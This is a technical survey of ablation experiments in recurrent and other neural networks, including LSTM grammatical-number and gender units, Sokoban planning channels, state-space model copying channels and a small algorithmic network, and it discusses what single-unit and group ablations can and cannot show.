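Deleting the sentiment unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points, and slightly raised it on the Stanford reviews. When Donnelly and Roegiest trained a classifier on each unit separately, some other units performed about as well as the sentiment unit.

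Using the Stanford reviews, they then deleted units cumulatively, from the highest classifier weight to the lowest. Accuracy fell to the sentiment unit's level only when about 100 units were left. They don't specify whether they ranked the weights by signed value or by magnitude. If they used signed value, units with strongly negative weights, which are also informative, would have been among the last deleted. A further test avoids this problem by using random sets of 100 units. They drew 1,000 such sets, and most of the resulting classifiers beat the sentiment unit alone.

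The sentiment information was therefore not confined to one unit. But the deletions only removed inputs to the classifier, which Donnelly and Roegiest then retrained on the remaining units. The language model ran intact, so these were not ablations of the recurrent network. The other units may have carried sentiment information only because the sentiment unit had been feeding them at every step, as Q feeds P in the example above. Zeroing the sentiment unit while the network processes text might have removed the information from all the other units or from none of them.

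The information a classifier can get from the units also depends on when it reads them. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford test review cut the accuracy of the all-unit classifier from 91.76% to 52.17%, but a classifier that used each unit's average over the whole review still scored 89.13%. The final state evidently depends too heavily on the last few words.

In their one change to the running language model, Radford and colleagues fixed the sentiment unit at +1 or −1 at every step while the model generated reviews, which came out mostly positive or mostly negative to match. They illustrated the effect with sample reviews and didn't measure its size. The result shows that the unit influences the output, which no classifier result could show, but not that the network needs the unit. Strongly changing one unit may change the text even if other units could do its normal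 work.

Neither paper reports the unit's leave-one-out drop in bits per byte, the figure that would bear on the predictive gap.

### Selective units and important units

In 2018, researchers at DeepMind tested directly whether selective units matter more, using feedforward image classifiers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored each unit by

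$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activity for the class that excites it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean activity over all other classes. A unit that averages 0.8 for cats and 0.2 for everything else scores 0.6. They then set each unit to zero and measured the rise in loss.

In a network that classified handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was 0.095. In a network trained on small colour photographs it was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage, although nearly all of that relationship came from the early layers. Results were similar when selectivity was replaced with mutual information, which also counts small amounts of information about every class. Morcos and Barrett (2018) summed up the finding in a plain-language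 account, *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, writing that "cat neurons" are no more important than confusing ones.

These experiments tested selectivity for whole classes, not for simpler features. They also ablated one unit at a time, so they could have missed the importance of selective units that had duplicates. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a follow-up that penalised class selectivity during training instead of ablating single units. The networks could learn their tasks without class-selective units, and in some cases selectivity made the networks perform worse.

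Later work on recurrent networks found a similar mismatch. In *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023) trained a network of 4,096 ReLU units to track its position from its velocity. Some units came to resemble grid cells, brain cells that fire at regularly spaced locations and that many neuroscientists believe support this kind of navigation. Silencing units from among the 604 most grid-like increased the position error about as much as silencing random units.

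Another group of 604 units responded mostly in bands across the space, and their joint activity traced out a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Silencing 200 of these units broke up the torus and almost completely destroyed the network's ability to track its position. Only 56 units belonged to both groups, fewer than the 89 or so expected by chance. Selecting units by their resemblance to grid cells would therefore have missed most of the ones the network needed.

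The same measure of selectivity can predict the effects of ablation in one recurrent network and fail in another. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* compared networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks, using two of them as a test: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. The researchers assigned units to one of these two tasks by how much more their activity varied in that task than in the other, then ablated each group. Their index of separation is high when ablating each group harms performance on its assigned task but not on the other.

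With softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, 74% of units specialised in one task and the index was 0.59. With tanh, 30% specialised and the index was 0.00, because ablating the units that seemed to specialise in one task also impaired performance on the other.

Units can respond selectively before any training. In the network from *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors*, 21.0% of units were "time cells", each active at a particular moment in a delay. The sequence of time cells was present before training because of how the researchers set the starting weights. Networks with random starting weights reached comparable accuracy without developing such a sequence, so the task didn't require it.

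### Activity and causal contribution

A unit that is almost silent can still matter to a network's output. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, found an example in an echo state network, a recurrent network in which only the output layer is trained and the recurrent weights stay random. The network had 36 units and continued a chaotic time series by feeding each output back into itself. They removed many combinations of units and, for each time step, averaged how much each unit changed the output.

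Unit 32 contributed heavily to the output even though its activity stayed close to zero, between −0.0003 and 0.007 on a scale from −1 to 1. Across the network, a unit's activity and its contribution could be positively correlated, negatively correlated or unrelated, even for units with very similar activity.

The output weights partly explain this. The unit with the largest weight had a small range of activity and a large range of contributions, while the unit with the smallest weight showed the reverse. The pattern held in 50 repetitions with different random seeds. Interactions between units explain the rest, and feedback probably increases their effect because a slight change to a chaotic series can grow at every step.

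Fakhar and colleagues measured contributions to the output signal, not to its accuracy. A unit with a large contribution may push the signal away from the correct values, so a large contribution alone doesn't show that the network needs the unit.

### Information relays

A better measure of information would count only what the rest of the network lacks. Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025), in *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, used one of this kind and tested it by removing units. They trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs (a simpler relative of the LSTM), each with 12 hidden units. In one task the network had to remember three bits, and in the other the size, direction and brightness of a moving block. For a set of units $Y_R$, with $Y_0$ as all the others, the relayed information is

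$$I_R = H(X_{\text{in}}; X_{\text{out}}; Y_R \mid Y_0)$$

A set of units is scored by the information it shares with both the input and the correct output, excluding any that the remaining units also have. If units A and B are copies, A alone scores zero and the pair gets full credit, which matches what ablating each set would destroy. Testing all 4,096 possible sets would be slow, and much slower in larger networks, so the researchers started with all 12 units and repeatedly dropped the one whose removal lost the least information.

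They then set the chosen units to zero at one time step, just after the network had received all its information. Removing the units that relayed a particular item, such as the block's size, reduced accuracy on that item more than on the other two. This held for all three types of network and both tasks, averaged over 20 trained networks each. Removing large sets of units reduced accuracy on all three items.

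The measure also showed that information can move between units. In LSTMs and GRUs, the information settled into particular units after about three steps. In simple recurrent networks, it kept moving from unit to unit when they were trained with a fixed delay before the answer, but stayed in place when the delay varied during training. Where the information moves, one-step ablations would therefore identify different units depending on the step.

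### Readable units as candidates

The case for looking at readable and selective units is that they are cheap to find and often do turn out to matter. In a 2019 study, Xin, Lin and Yu (2019), in *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?*, trained an LSTM with 50 hidden units to label names of people, places and organisations in text. They scored the sensitivity of unit $i$ to label $j$ as

$$s_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[V_{ji} h_{t,i} \mid \text{label } j] - \mathbb{E}[V_{ji} h_{t,i} \mid \text{other labels}]$$

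where $V_{ji}$ is the weight from the unit to the label's output score, and the averages run over words to which the network gave label $j$ and over all other words. Because the score includes the output weight, a unit like P, which nothing downstream receives, would score zero. (It leaves out the unit's influence through the recurrent weights, though.)

Xin and colleagues ranked units on one set of sentences and zeroed them cumulatively on another. Accuracy on the matching label fell much faster than on other labels. Overall accuracy barely changed, probably because most words in the text are not names.

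*Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks* (2018) used the strength of each unit's response to predict how much removing that unit would hurt performance in LSTMs with 128 units. Response strength predicted the damage in networks trained on carbon dioxide data and on handwritten digits, but only weakly in one trained on stock prices.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) used probes to find neurons in transformers that were active almost only on one kind of text, such as French, and then ablated them. Removing one neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion, and barely changed the loss on other text. The neurons found by the probes did contribute to performance, but ablation was needed to measure how much.

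Researchers can also start with ablation, as Lakretz and colleagues did when they ablated every unit of their LSTM to find those that mattered for verb agreement. In larger networks, ablating only a shortlist of readable units saves a great deal of computation, but it would leave out a nearly silent unit like Fakhar and colleagues' unit 32. Ablating a random sample of the omitted units, singly and in groups, gives some idea of how much the shortlist missed.

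## When a few units dominate

Two of the 1,300 units that Lakretz and colleagues ablated in 2019 stood out for their effect on subject-verb agreement. The units belonged to an LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had trained to predict the next word of English Wikipedia, with no special training on agreement. Lakretz and colleagues tested the network on 600 generated sentences for each combination of structure and noun number. Ablating unit 776 reduced accuracy on sentences like "the boys near the car greet the guy" from 92.0% to 48.0%. Ablating unit 988 reduced accuracy on the reverse case, "the boy near the cars greets the guy", from 87.2% to 54.2%.

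Ablating unit 776 hurt performance only when the subject was plural, and ablating unit 988 did so only when it was singular. No other unit's ablation consistently reduced performance to around chance on the hard sentences, in which the noun between subject and verb differs in number from the subject.

### Losing more than the whole gap

Guessing scores 50%, so the network's predictive gap on the first kind of sentence is 42.0 percentage points. Ablating unit 776 lowers accuracy by 44.0 points, about 105% of that gap. Ablating unit 988 lowers accuracy by 33.0 points, about 89% of a 37.2-point gap.

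A unit can account for more than the whole gap because an ablated network doesn't have to fall back on guessing. In "the boys near the car", the correct verb is plural and the nearest noun is singular. If the remaining units lean towards the singular, the network gets fewer than half of these sentences right, and its value relative to chance is negative. For a network that starts above chance,

$$\frac{v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})}{v(N)} > 1 \quad \text{whenever} \quad v(N \setminus \{i\}) < 0$$

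The 105% is weak evidence of such a lean, though. With 600 sentences, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 2 points, so 48.0% is indistinguishable from chance. The evidence is clearer for "The boys near Pat", where accuracy was 39.9%. Its share of 153% is partly due to a small denominator, since the intact network's accuracy was only 68.9%.

| Sentence | Intact accuracy | Unit ablated | Accuracy after | Share of gap lost |
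|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 776 | 48.0% | 105% |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | 988 | 54.2% | 89% |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2% | 776 | 63.7% | 72% |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2% | 988 | 54.0% | 90% |
| The boys near Pat greet | 68.9% | 776 | 39.9% | 153% |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 776 | 78.3% | 42% |
| The boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3% | 776 | 79.2% | 41% |
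| The boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7% | 988 | 82% | 34% |
| Mixed natural sentences | 93.9% | 776 | 75.3% | 42% |

(Lakretz and colleagues printed only drops of at least 10 points, so smaller effects are missing.)

Unit 776's share runs from 41% to 153% depending on the sentence. It also depends on the mix of sentences in the test. If half the sentences came from the first row and half from the second, the gap would be 39.6 points. Unit 776 would account for 56% of that gap and unit 988 for 42%, assuming each unit had no effect on the other's sentences.

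The last row comes from a standard test set of natural sentences, which mixes many structures. On this set, ablating unit 776, the plural unit, still lowered accuracy by 18.6 points, but ablating unit 988, the singular unit, had no comparable effect. A researcher with only this test set would have missed unit 988.

### How one cell stores the number

An LSTM cell can carry the subject's number to the verb only if its forget gate stays very close to 1 and its input gate stays close to 0 during the words in between. With the forget gate at 0.9, only 59% of the stored value would be left after five words.

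Lakretz and colleagues recorded the gates of both units and found that they behaved almost exactly this way. Unit 776's input gate opens at a plural subject and then closes, while its forget gate stays high until the verb. Unit 988 does the same for singular subjects. The only difference is that the input gate stays slightly open for the word after the subject, perhaps because that word could be the second half of a compound noun.

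The output weights fit the same account. Each unit stores its grammatical number as a negative value, and its weights to verbs of that number are also negative, so the product is positive and raises those verbs' scores. The weights of two arbitrarily chosen units didn't separate singular verbs from plural ones.

The number units still need a signal to open and close their gates at the right words. To find its source, Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression to predict how many phrases were open at each word, and picked out the units with unusually large weights. One of them, unit 1150, stays active from the subject to the verb, and its activity drops right afterwards. It has exceptionally strong positive weights to the forget gates of both number units and strong negative weights to their input gates, so while it is active it pushes both units to keep what they have stored and ignore new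 input.

That account of unit 1150 comes from its activity and weights, not from cutting those connections. When Lakretz and colleagues ablated all the syntax units together, accuracy on most of the hard sentences fell significantly more than when they ablated random groups of the same size. But when they ablated each of the 1,300 units singly, losing unit 1150 did not consistently reduce the network's accuracy to chance. Other units probably help to control the gates.

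### Short-range number units

The network scored 100% on simple sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", and single-unit ablations showed that no unit on its own was needed for that score.

To find out why, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the subject's number from all the units except 776 and 988. They trained it on activity at the subject, then applied it to later words in sentences whose two nouns differed in number. The classifier worked for several words but became systematically wrong at the second noun, because the other units had switched to encoding the number of the most recent noun.

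They identified ten such short-range units in the second layer. Ablating them reduced accuracy on the easy sentences more than ablating random groups of ten did ($p < 0.01$ against 1,000 random groups), although the paper doesn't give the size of the drop.

The short-range units also help explain the table. Without unit 776, the network still scored 78.3% on "the boys near the cars" but only 48.0% on "the boys near the car". When the second noun is plural, the short-range units favor the correct plural verb, but they do so because of "cars" rather than the subject, "boys".

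The short-range units may also cause errors in the intact network. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the two long-range units almost always held the correct grammatical number even when the network chose the wrong verb. This suggests that the short-range units had outweighed them, but Lakretz and colleagues did not test this.

### Twenty Italian networks

The results from a single English network could have been a fluke. Lakretz and colleagues said that their key findings held in other training runs, but Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested this more fully in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. They took an Italian LSTM of the same size and trained 19 more from different random starting weights.

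No single ablation brought accuracy to chance in these 20 networks. In the original Italian network, ablating the most important unit, number 815, lowered accuracy from 94% to 75% when a plural subject was followed by a singular noun, which is 43% of the way to chance. When a singular subject was followed by a plural noun, accuracy fell by only 3 points.

The researchers therefore used top-k ablation. They ranked all 1,300 units by the damage from ablating each one alone, then ablated the top one, the top two, and so on up to ten. For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, average accuracy fell to chance when two units were ablated, and every network reached chance with fewer than four ablated, which is under 0.4% of its units.

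Accuracy then kept falling, to an average of about 10%, which means the networks chose the singular verb about nine times out of ten. A network that went from 94% to 10% would have lost 191% of its gap above chance.

Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues concluded that all 20 networks had a default bias towards the singular. The short-range units could cause the same errors when the subject is plural and the nearest noun is singular. They should then cause just as many errors when the subject is singular and the nearest noun is plural, but accuracy on those sentences stayed higher at every stage of the ablation. Some default is needed to explain this difference, though the nearest noun may also contribute to the errors. Testing sentences with two plural nouns would help distinguish these effects, because a default would favour the wrong verb and the nearest noun would favour the right one.

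Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, found further evidence for a default by splitting the English network's predictions into contributions from different sources instead of ablating units. The network appeared to have the singular built into its weights and to need evidence from the words to predict the plural. The English ablations are partly consistent with this. When both nouns have the same number, ablating the plural unit lowers performance by 21 points, while ablating the singular unit lowers it by less than 10. But ablating the singular unit does great damage when a plural noun intervenes, so the English default is evidently too weak to overcome that noun by itself.

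Transformers, which have no recurrent hidden state, show a similar asymmetry. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) removed features that marked a plural subject, and the models switched to singular verbs. Removing features that marked a singular subject had less effect.

Most of the Italian networks stored number the way the English one did. In 19 of the 20, the top unit's gates protected its content between the subject and the verb. Seven of those units held both numbers. Unit 815, for example, takes a positive value for plural and a negative one for singular. The English network used a separate unit for each number. In this part of the study, the researchers recorded gates and cell values but did not intervene on them.

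They also repeated the ablations for gender, using sentences in which a noun of the other gender comes between the subject and an adjective that has to match it. Average accuracy fell sharply after they ablated one unit and was near chance after three, at 56% for masculine subjects and 52% for feminine ones. They found no default gender.

### A prediction about nested sentences

If so few units carry number over a distance, a network should struggle to carry two numbers at once. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues tested this with sentences like "the boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters". The network has to hold the number of "boy" until "knows" and, in between, the number of "farmer" until "watches". Unit 815 is already storing the number of "boy" when the network reads "farmer".

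As expected, the intact network failed on the inner verb when the two subjects differed in number. It did worse than chance, usually giving the verb the number of the outer subject. It stayed above chance on the outer verb, even though the outer verb is further from its subject, and on the inner verb when nothing separated it from its subject, as in "the boy that the farmer watches", where the short-range units can help. It made almost no errors when one dependency ended before the next began.

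This is better evidence than another ablation would have been, because the researchers predicted the failure from the mechanism and then found it in an undamaged network. It isn't conclusive, however. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021) reported the same kind of failure in models that do not have to keep the subject's number in a single recurrent cell, so nesting may be hard for language models for other reasons, such as its rarity in ordinary text.

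Rarity isn't the whole explanation either. In *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?* (2021), Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues report that recurrent networks trained on artificial languages with deep nesting could handle longer distances at a familiar depth. Even networks trained on nesting up to five levels deep failed on deeper sentences, and they too had developed a sparse agreement mechanism.

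### French gender

In the French sentence "la robe avec le sac est bleue" (the dress with the bag is blue), the adjective has to be feminine to match "robe", although the nearer noun, "sac", is masculine. *Do LSTMs See Gender?* (2022) found that an LSTM handled French gender agreement well and suggested lesions as a way to find the units responsible. Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025) tried this in *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*. They trained eight LSTMs, each with 1,300 units, on French Wikipedia and ablated the units one at a time.

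Each network has between one and five critical units according to the paper's abstract, but the paper's table of named units lists one to three. Ablating one of them lowered accuracy by more than 40% in some constructions with an interfering noun. In the most closely studied network, unit 870 mattered for plural nouns and unit 1098 for both singular and plural ones. Unit 958 mattered over longer distances or when another noun interfered. The gender units were needed for both adjectives and past participles.

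Ablation disrupted feminine agreement far more than masculine. Sukumaran and colleagues suggest that masculine may be a default, or may be encoded redundantly or diffusely. Single-unit ablation can't distinguish between these explanations, because both predict little damage to masculine agreement. A network that had lost all information about gender and always chose the masculine would score 100% on masculine nouns. The Italian networks showed no such default, so the default may depend on the language, the training text or the test sentences.

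The damage from ablation is the causal evidence here. The researchers also recorded gates and cell values, and plotted the units' activity, which formed separate clusters for each gender. Those observations support the labels "gender unit" and "syntax unit" but do not test them.

### Kick neurons

A few units can also dominate in networks that store nothing as simple as grammatical number. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained simple recurrent networks to imitate a hidden Markov model, which moves between a few hidden states with fixed probabilities and emits a symbol at each step, with odds that depend on the current state. The networks received only random noise as input and had to produce sequences with the same statistics as the model's.

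The main example is a recurrent network with 150 ReLU units that imitates a model with two states. Its activity stays for a while in one region, where one symbol is most likely, then moves quickly to another region, where a different symbol is most likely. Without noise, the activity settles at a single point and stops moving between regions.

Two groups of three units trigger the crossings, one group for each direction. Torre and colleagues call them kick neurons. While the network lingers, a kick neuron's total input is well below zero, so ReLU keeps it silent. As the activity drifts towards the edge of the region, that input approaches zero, and a little noise can then switch the unit on. The three units in a group excite each other and inhibit the opposing three. About 70 other units, in two populations, accumulate the noise and push the kick neurons towards or away from their threshold.

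Torre and colleagues identified the kick neurons by this pattern of activity, then manipulated them. Silencing a group trapped the network in its current region, and doubling the group's activity made the network overshoot the other region. As a control, they manipulated units outside the noise-accumulating populations, and the network kept switching between regions.

Removing the noise input to the population that drives the kick neurons, while leaving the kick neurons themselves intact, also trapped the network. So the six kick neurons are necessary for switching, but the 70 or so other units largely determine when it happens. Silencing only the kick neurons would have suggested that switching involves just 4% of the network, when about half of it takes part.

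Torre and colleagues silenced the kick neurons in groups, so their results don't show what each neuron contributes. They judged the interventions by the path of the network's activity and its stability, not by how well the output still matched the target statistics, so the results don't show what share of a predictive gap the neurons account for. They intervened only on the two-state network. They found similar connections in the networks that imitate other models but reported no equivalent test.

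### From dominance to location

None of these studies shows that a whole function is located in the dominant units. In the English network, "number agreement" is too broad a name for what units 776 and 988 do, because the network still gets agreement right in simple sentences without either of them. These units carry the subject's number past other words, and they are most critical when one of those words is a noun with a different number.

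Even for that job, the ablations show only that the network depends on the two units. Neither unit identifies the subject, and both rely on other units to control their gates. Similarly, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a transformer's agreement circuit, made up of one attention head and 13 neurons, as transporting grammatical number to the verb, not constructing it.

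A network can also stop working when it loses just a few units. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), masking three neurons out of more than 1.1 billion made a transformer's language ability collapse completely. Their absence probably puts the rest of the model into a state in which it can't work, so the collapse doesn't show that those three neurons contain the model's knowledge of language.

Ablating unit 776 causes much more selective damage. It affects plural subjects but largely spares singular ones, and it spares simple sentences, whereas a general breakdown would affect them all. Together with the gate recordings, the output weights and the nested sentences, this is good evidence that the unit stores the plural. The evidence is weaker for the sentiment unit, because nobody reported how much performance drops when that unit alone is removed.

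Selective damage still doesn't mean that the information is confined to the critical units. In the position-tracking network of *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, location is spread over many neurons. Yet neurons with similar activity, or similar contributions to the main pattern of activity, could differ greatly in their effect on where the agent stopped. The paper describes this as "concentrated causal leverage within an otherwise distributed code". Its networks have no gates, so gating isn't required for a few units to have a large influence. (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues speculate that gating encourages a network to keep a simple feature in one unit, because each gate acts on one cell, but they didn't test this.)

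To support the claim that two units perform long-distance agreement, researchers would need a keep-only test, in which they ablate the other 1,298 units and check whether the network still predicts the right verb. The network would almost certainly fail, since the pair would no longer receive a signal that a subject had appeared. It would be more useful to measure how many other units the pair depends on, and later researchers have approached this with learned masks. Lakretz and colleagues' single-unit ablations can't provide that number, partly because if two units can substitute for each other, removing either one alone has little effect and both look dispensable.

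## When dozens of units are needed

A recurrent network that plays Sokoban stores its plans in dozens of hidden units. Boxes can be pushed but not pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network therefore has to compute a route for each of the four boxes before it commits to one. Taufeeque and colleagues found these routes in its hidden state.

The network has three layers of 32 channels each, or 96 in all, and it runs the three layers three times before every move. Each channel is a grid of 100 units on a 10 × 10 board, which makes 9,600 hidden units. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel and sorted them by what a high value marks:

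| Group | Channels | What a high value marks |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The direction in which a box will be pushed from that square |
| Agent movement | 10 | The direction in which the player will move from that square |
| Combined path | 29 | Movements in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The player's next move |
| Entity | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the player |
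| Unlabelled | 21 | No clear pattern |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. If the network plans to push a box two squares down and then two squares right, "down" channels are active at the first two squares of the route and "right" channels at the next two.

The recurrent weights build these routes by copying activity from one square to the next in the channel's direction, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative values, which travel back along a blocked route and erase it. When two directions compete for the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. After Taufeeque and colleagues zeroed the weights between the "down" and "right" box channels, two competing routes both stayed active.

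### Removing a channel's memory

To remove only a channel's memory, Taufeeque and colleagues set the channel's previous value to zero and recomputed its activation from the previous observation alone. The channel can then hold only what can be computed from that observation. Zeroing the whole channel would also have removed what it computes from the current board. They call their method a single-step ablation because the channel's memory reaches back one step, not because they ablate it at only one moment. The method also keeps activations closer to those that occurred in training, so abnormal values should cause less of the drop in performance.

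Removing the stored state of all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. The groups differ in size, so the researchers also tried a random 37 of the path channels, which cut it by 41.3%. (These are percentages of the intact network's solve rate on medium-difficulty levels, not percentage points.)

The comparison between the two sets of 37 is good evidence that the path channels store most of the network's memory of its plan, but weaker evidence that they contribute equally. The random set contained 63% of the path channels and caused 72% of the full drop. If the channels' contributions simply added up, a random 63% of them would cause 63% of the full drop on average, however unequal the contributions were. Inequality would show up in the differences between random sets. If one channel dominated, some sets would cause nearly the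 full drop and others almost none. Repeating the test with many random sets, or removing the memory of one channel at a time, would show how evenly the channels contribute.

Despite the 10.5% figure, the network can't do without the other 37 channels. They include the eight next-action channels, and when Taufeeque and colleagues edited those to favour a different move, the player's move changed at least 98.9% of the time. These channels are vital, but the network recomputes them at every move, so erasing their memory does little harm. Recomputation probably also lets a network without path memory solve easier levels, by rebuilding a short plan from the board each time.

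### A distributed plan that researchers can read

The plan occupies 59 channels, or 5,900 units, but it is unusually easy to interpret. Each channel repeats one computation at every square, and most path channels differ only in direction, whether they track a box or the player, and how far ahead they look. A researcher therefore has to understand only a few roles.

An older method gave a less direct picture. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained linear probes on the same network and could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Each probe combined values from many channels. The 2025 study edited single channels according to their labels, over 10,000 moves, and had more influence on the player:

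| Edited feature | Success with probes | Success with channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 82.5% | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 20.7% | 53.2% |

The later study attributes the difference to the probes, which also gave weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan.

The explanation also helped to repair a failure. On a family of zig-zag levels, the network solved boards only up to 15 × 15, because activity in the path channels faded as the route got longer. Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 let it solve boards up to 25 × 25.

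Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain the 21 unlabelled channels or how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another. They found similar channels in four more networks trained from different random starting weights. An imperfect automatic labelling method identified 28 to 36 planning channels in each, compared with 38 in the main network. For this check, they compared activity and weights but didn't repeat the ablations.

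### State-space language models

Random channels are harder to interpret as a control when removing them also does a lot of damage. *Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2025) had this problem with three recurrent language models: Mamba and Falcon-Mamba, which are state-space models, and RecurrentGemma, which the study groups with them.

They tested a simple kind of copying. A prompt repeats one token (a word or piece of a word) several times with random tokens in between, and ends with that same token. A model that copies will give a raised probability to the tokens that followed it earlier. To find the channels responsible, the researchers scored each channel $c$ by

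$$s_c = \mathbb{E}\left[\left|u_c \cdot \frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial u_c}\right|\right]$$

where $u_c$ is what the channel adds to the model's running representation of the text, $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the token to be copied. The product estimates how much $\log p$ would change if $u_c$ went to zero. It is only an estimate, because it assumes that the effect grows in a straight line.

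They then zeroed $u_c$ for the highest-scoring 1%, 5% or 10% of channels, and for equal numbers of random channels. This removes a channel's output to later layers but doesn't change the recurrent state in its own layer. The figures below are drops in the copying signal, so a negative figure means the signal got stronger.

| Model | Channels chosen | 1% ablated | 5% ablated | 10% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
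| Mamba | High-scoring | 67.8% | 98.4% | 94.2% |
| Mamba | Random | −91.7% | 6.2% | 58.3% |
| RecurrentGemma | High-scoring | −17.2% | 68.2% | 96.9% |
| RecurrentGemma | Random | 9.6% | 43.2% | 58.9% |
| Falcon-Mamba | High-scoring | 11.2% | 92.6% | 90.4% |
| Falcon-Mamba | Random | 35.7% | 11.0% | 38.5% |

When 1% of channels were removed, losing high-scoring channels did more harm than losing random ones in Mamba, but less in the other two models. At 5%, losing high-scoring channels was clearly more harmful and nearly abolished copying in Mamba and Falcon-Mamba. At 10%, removing random channels also reduced the signal by between 38.5% and 58.9%, so part of the damage from removing high-scoring channels is probably general disruption.

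Bajaj and colleagues conclude that a sparse set of channels supports copying. The results at 5% support this if "sparse" means one channel in twenty rather than a handful. The 1% results are too erratic to be strong evidence. Removing random channels from Mamba nearly doubled its copying signal, which suggests a noisy measurement, and the published figures have no error margins. A second test, in which the model had to pick the right continuation from five similar ones, showed the same pattern for Mamba and RecurrentGemma. Falcon-Mamba was left out because it required too much computation.

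*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) identified channels that retain information over long stretches and ablated their forget gates in the three layers where such channels were most common. This significantly reduced recall of the first item in a list, while ablating random channels left performance largely intact.

### Sixteen units that all matter

A network can need every one of its units and still be tiny. The 16-unit network in AlgZoo reads ten numbers and reports the position of the second largest. ARC analysed it mainly through its weights, and found that units 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. After rescaling, their updates are approximately

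$$h_2' = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 + h_4), \qquad h_4' = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - h_2 - h_4)$$

where $x$ is the new number and the primes mark the new values. Both units start at zero. If the numbers are 3, 5 and 4, the pair $(h_2, h_4)$ goes from (0, 3) to (3, 2) to (5, 0), and the sum at each step is the largest number so far: 3, 5 and 5.

Zeroing unit 4 throughout leaves unit 2 at zero too, and the record disappears. Zeroing unit 2 leaves unit 4 at 3, then 2, then 2, which is no longer a useful record. Units 1, 6 and 7 take input from this pair. Unit 7, for example, computes how far the newest number falls short of the previous maximum. Ablating unit 2 therefore gives wrong inputs to at least four other units.

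ARC's post gives no ablation results, but Martin Keane, who replied to it, tried ablating units and found that almost all the ablations hurt accuracy dramatically. He concluded that the network uses all of its units. He didn't publish the individual drops in accuracy, so readers can't rank the units from his account.

These drops can't be separate shares of the network's performance. Guessing among ten positions would score 10%, so the predictive gap is 85.3 percentage points. If each of the 16 ablations lowered accuracy by 40 points, the drops would add up to 640 points, seven and a half times the gap. Large drops for nearly every unit are a sign of synergy, because each ablation removes the same performance, so the pattern is not distributed in the strict sense.

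Other findings in the replies to ARC's post suggest how the units work together. In another reply, a reader fitted the recurrent input to units 1, 6, 7 and 8 with a simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest, and the time since the largest appeared. The formula explained 99.2% of the variance, though only about 95% for some subsets of the data. Keane found that accuracy rose to 100% when he zeroed every input except the two largest numbers, so the other eight inputs cause the network's errors. He also found that the network seems to encode its answer in two ways, depending on whether the second-largest number comes before or after the largest.

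None of this is a full explanation. ARC fully understands a two-unit version of the network, which finds the second largest of two numbers and errs about once in 13,000 tries. It believes it more or less understands a four-unit version with 32 parameters. It has so far been unable to do the same for the 16-unit network, which has 432 parameters. Yet researchers can read a plan from the channels of the Sokoban network, which has 1.29 million parameters, so the number of units is evidently a poor guide to how hard a network is to understand.

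### Four readings of a flat pattern

A flat contribution pattern, in which no unit stands out, has at least four possible explanations. Different experiments would support each one:

| Possible explanation | Experiment | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| The units perform many different subtasks | Ablate each unit and score each subtask separately | Each unit's loss harms a different subtask |
| The units carry copies of one signal | Ablate them singly and together, then keep only one | Single drops are near zero, the joint drop is large, and one unit is enough |
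| One signal is spread over many units | Keep random sets of increasing size | Performance depends on how many units are left and hardly at all on which |
| Different inputs rely on different units | Measure the drops separately for each kind of input | A few units dominate on each kind |

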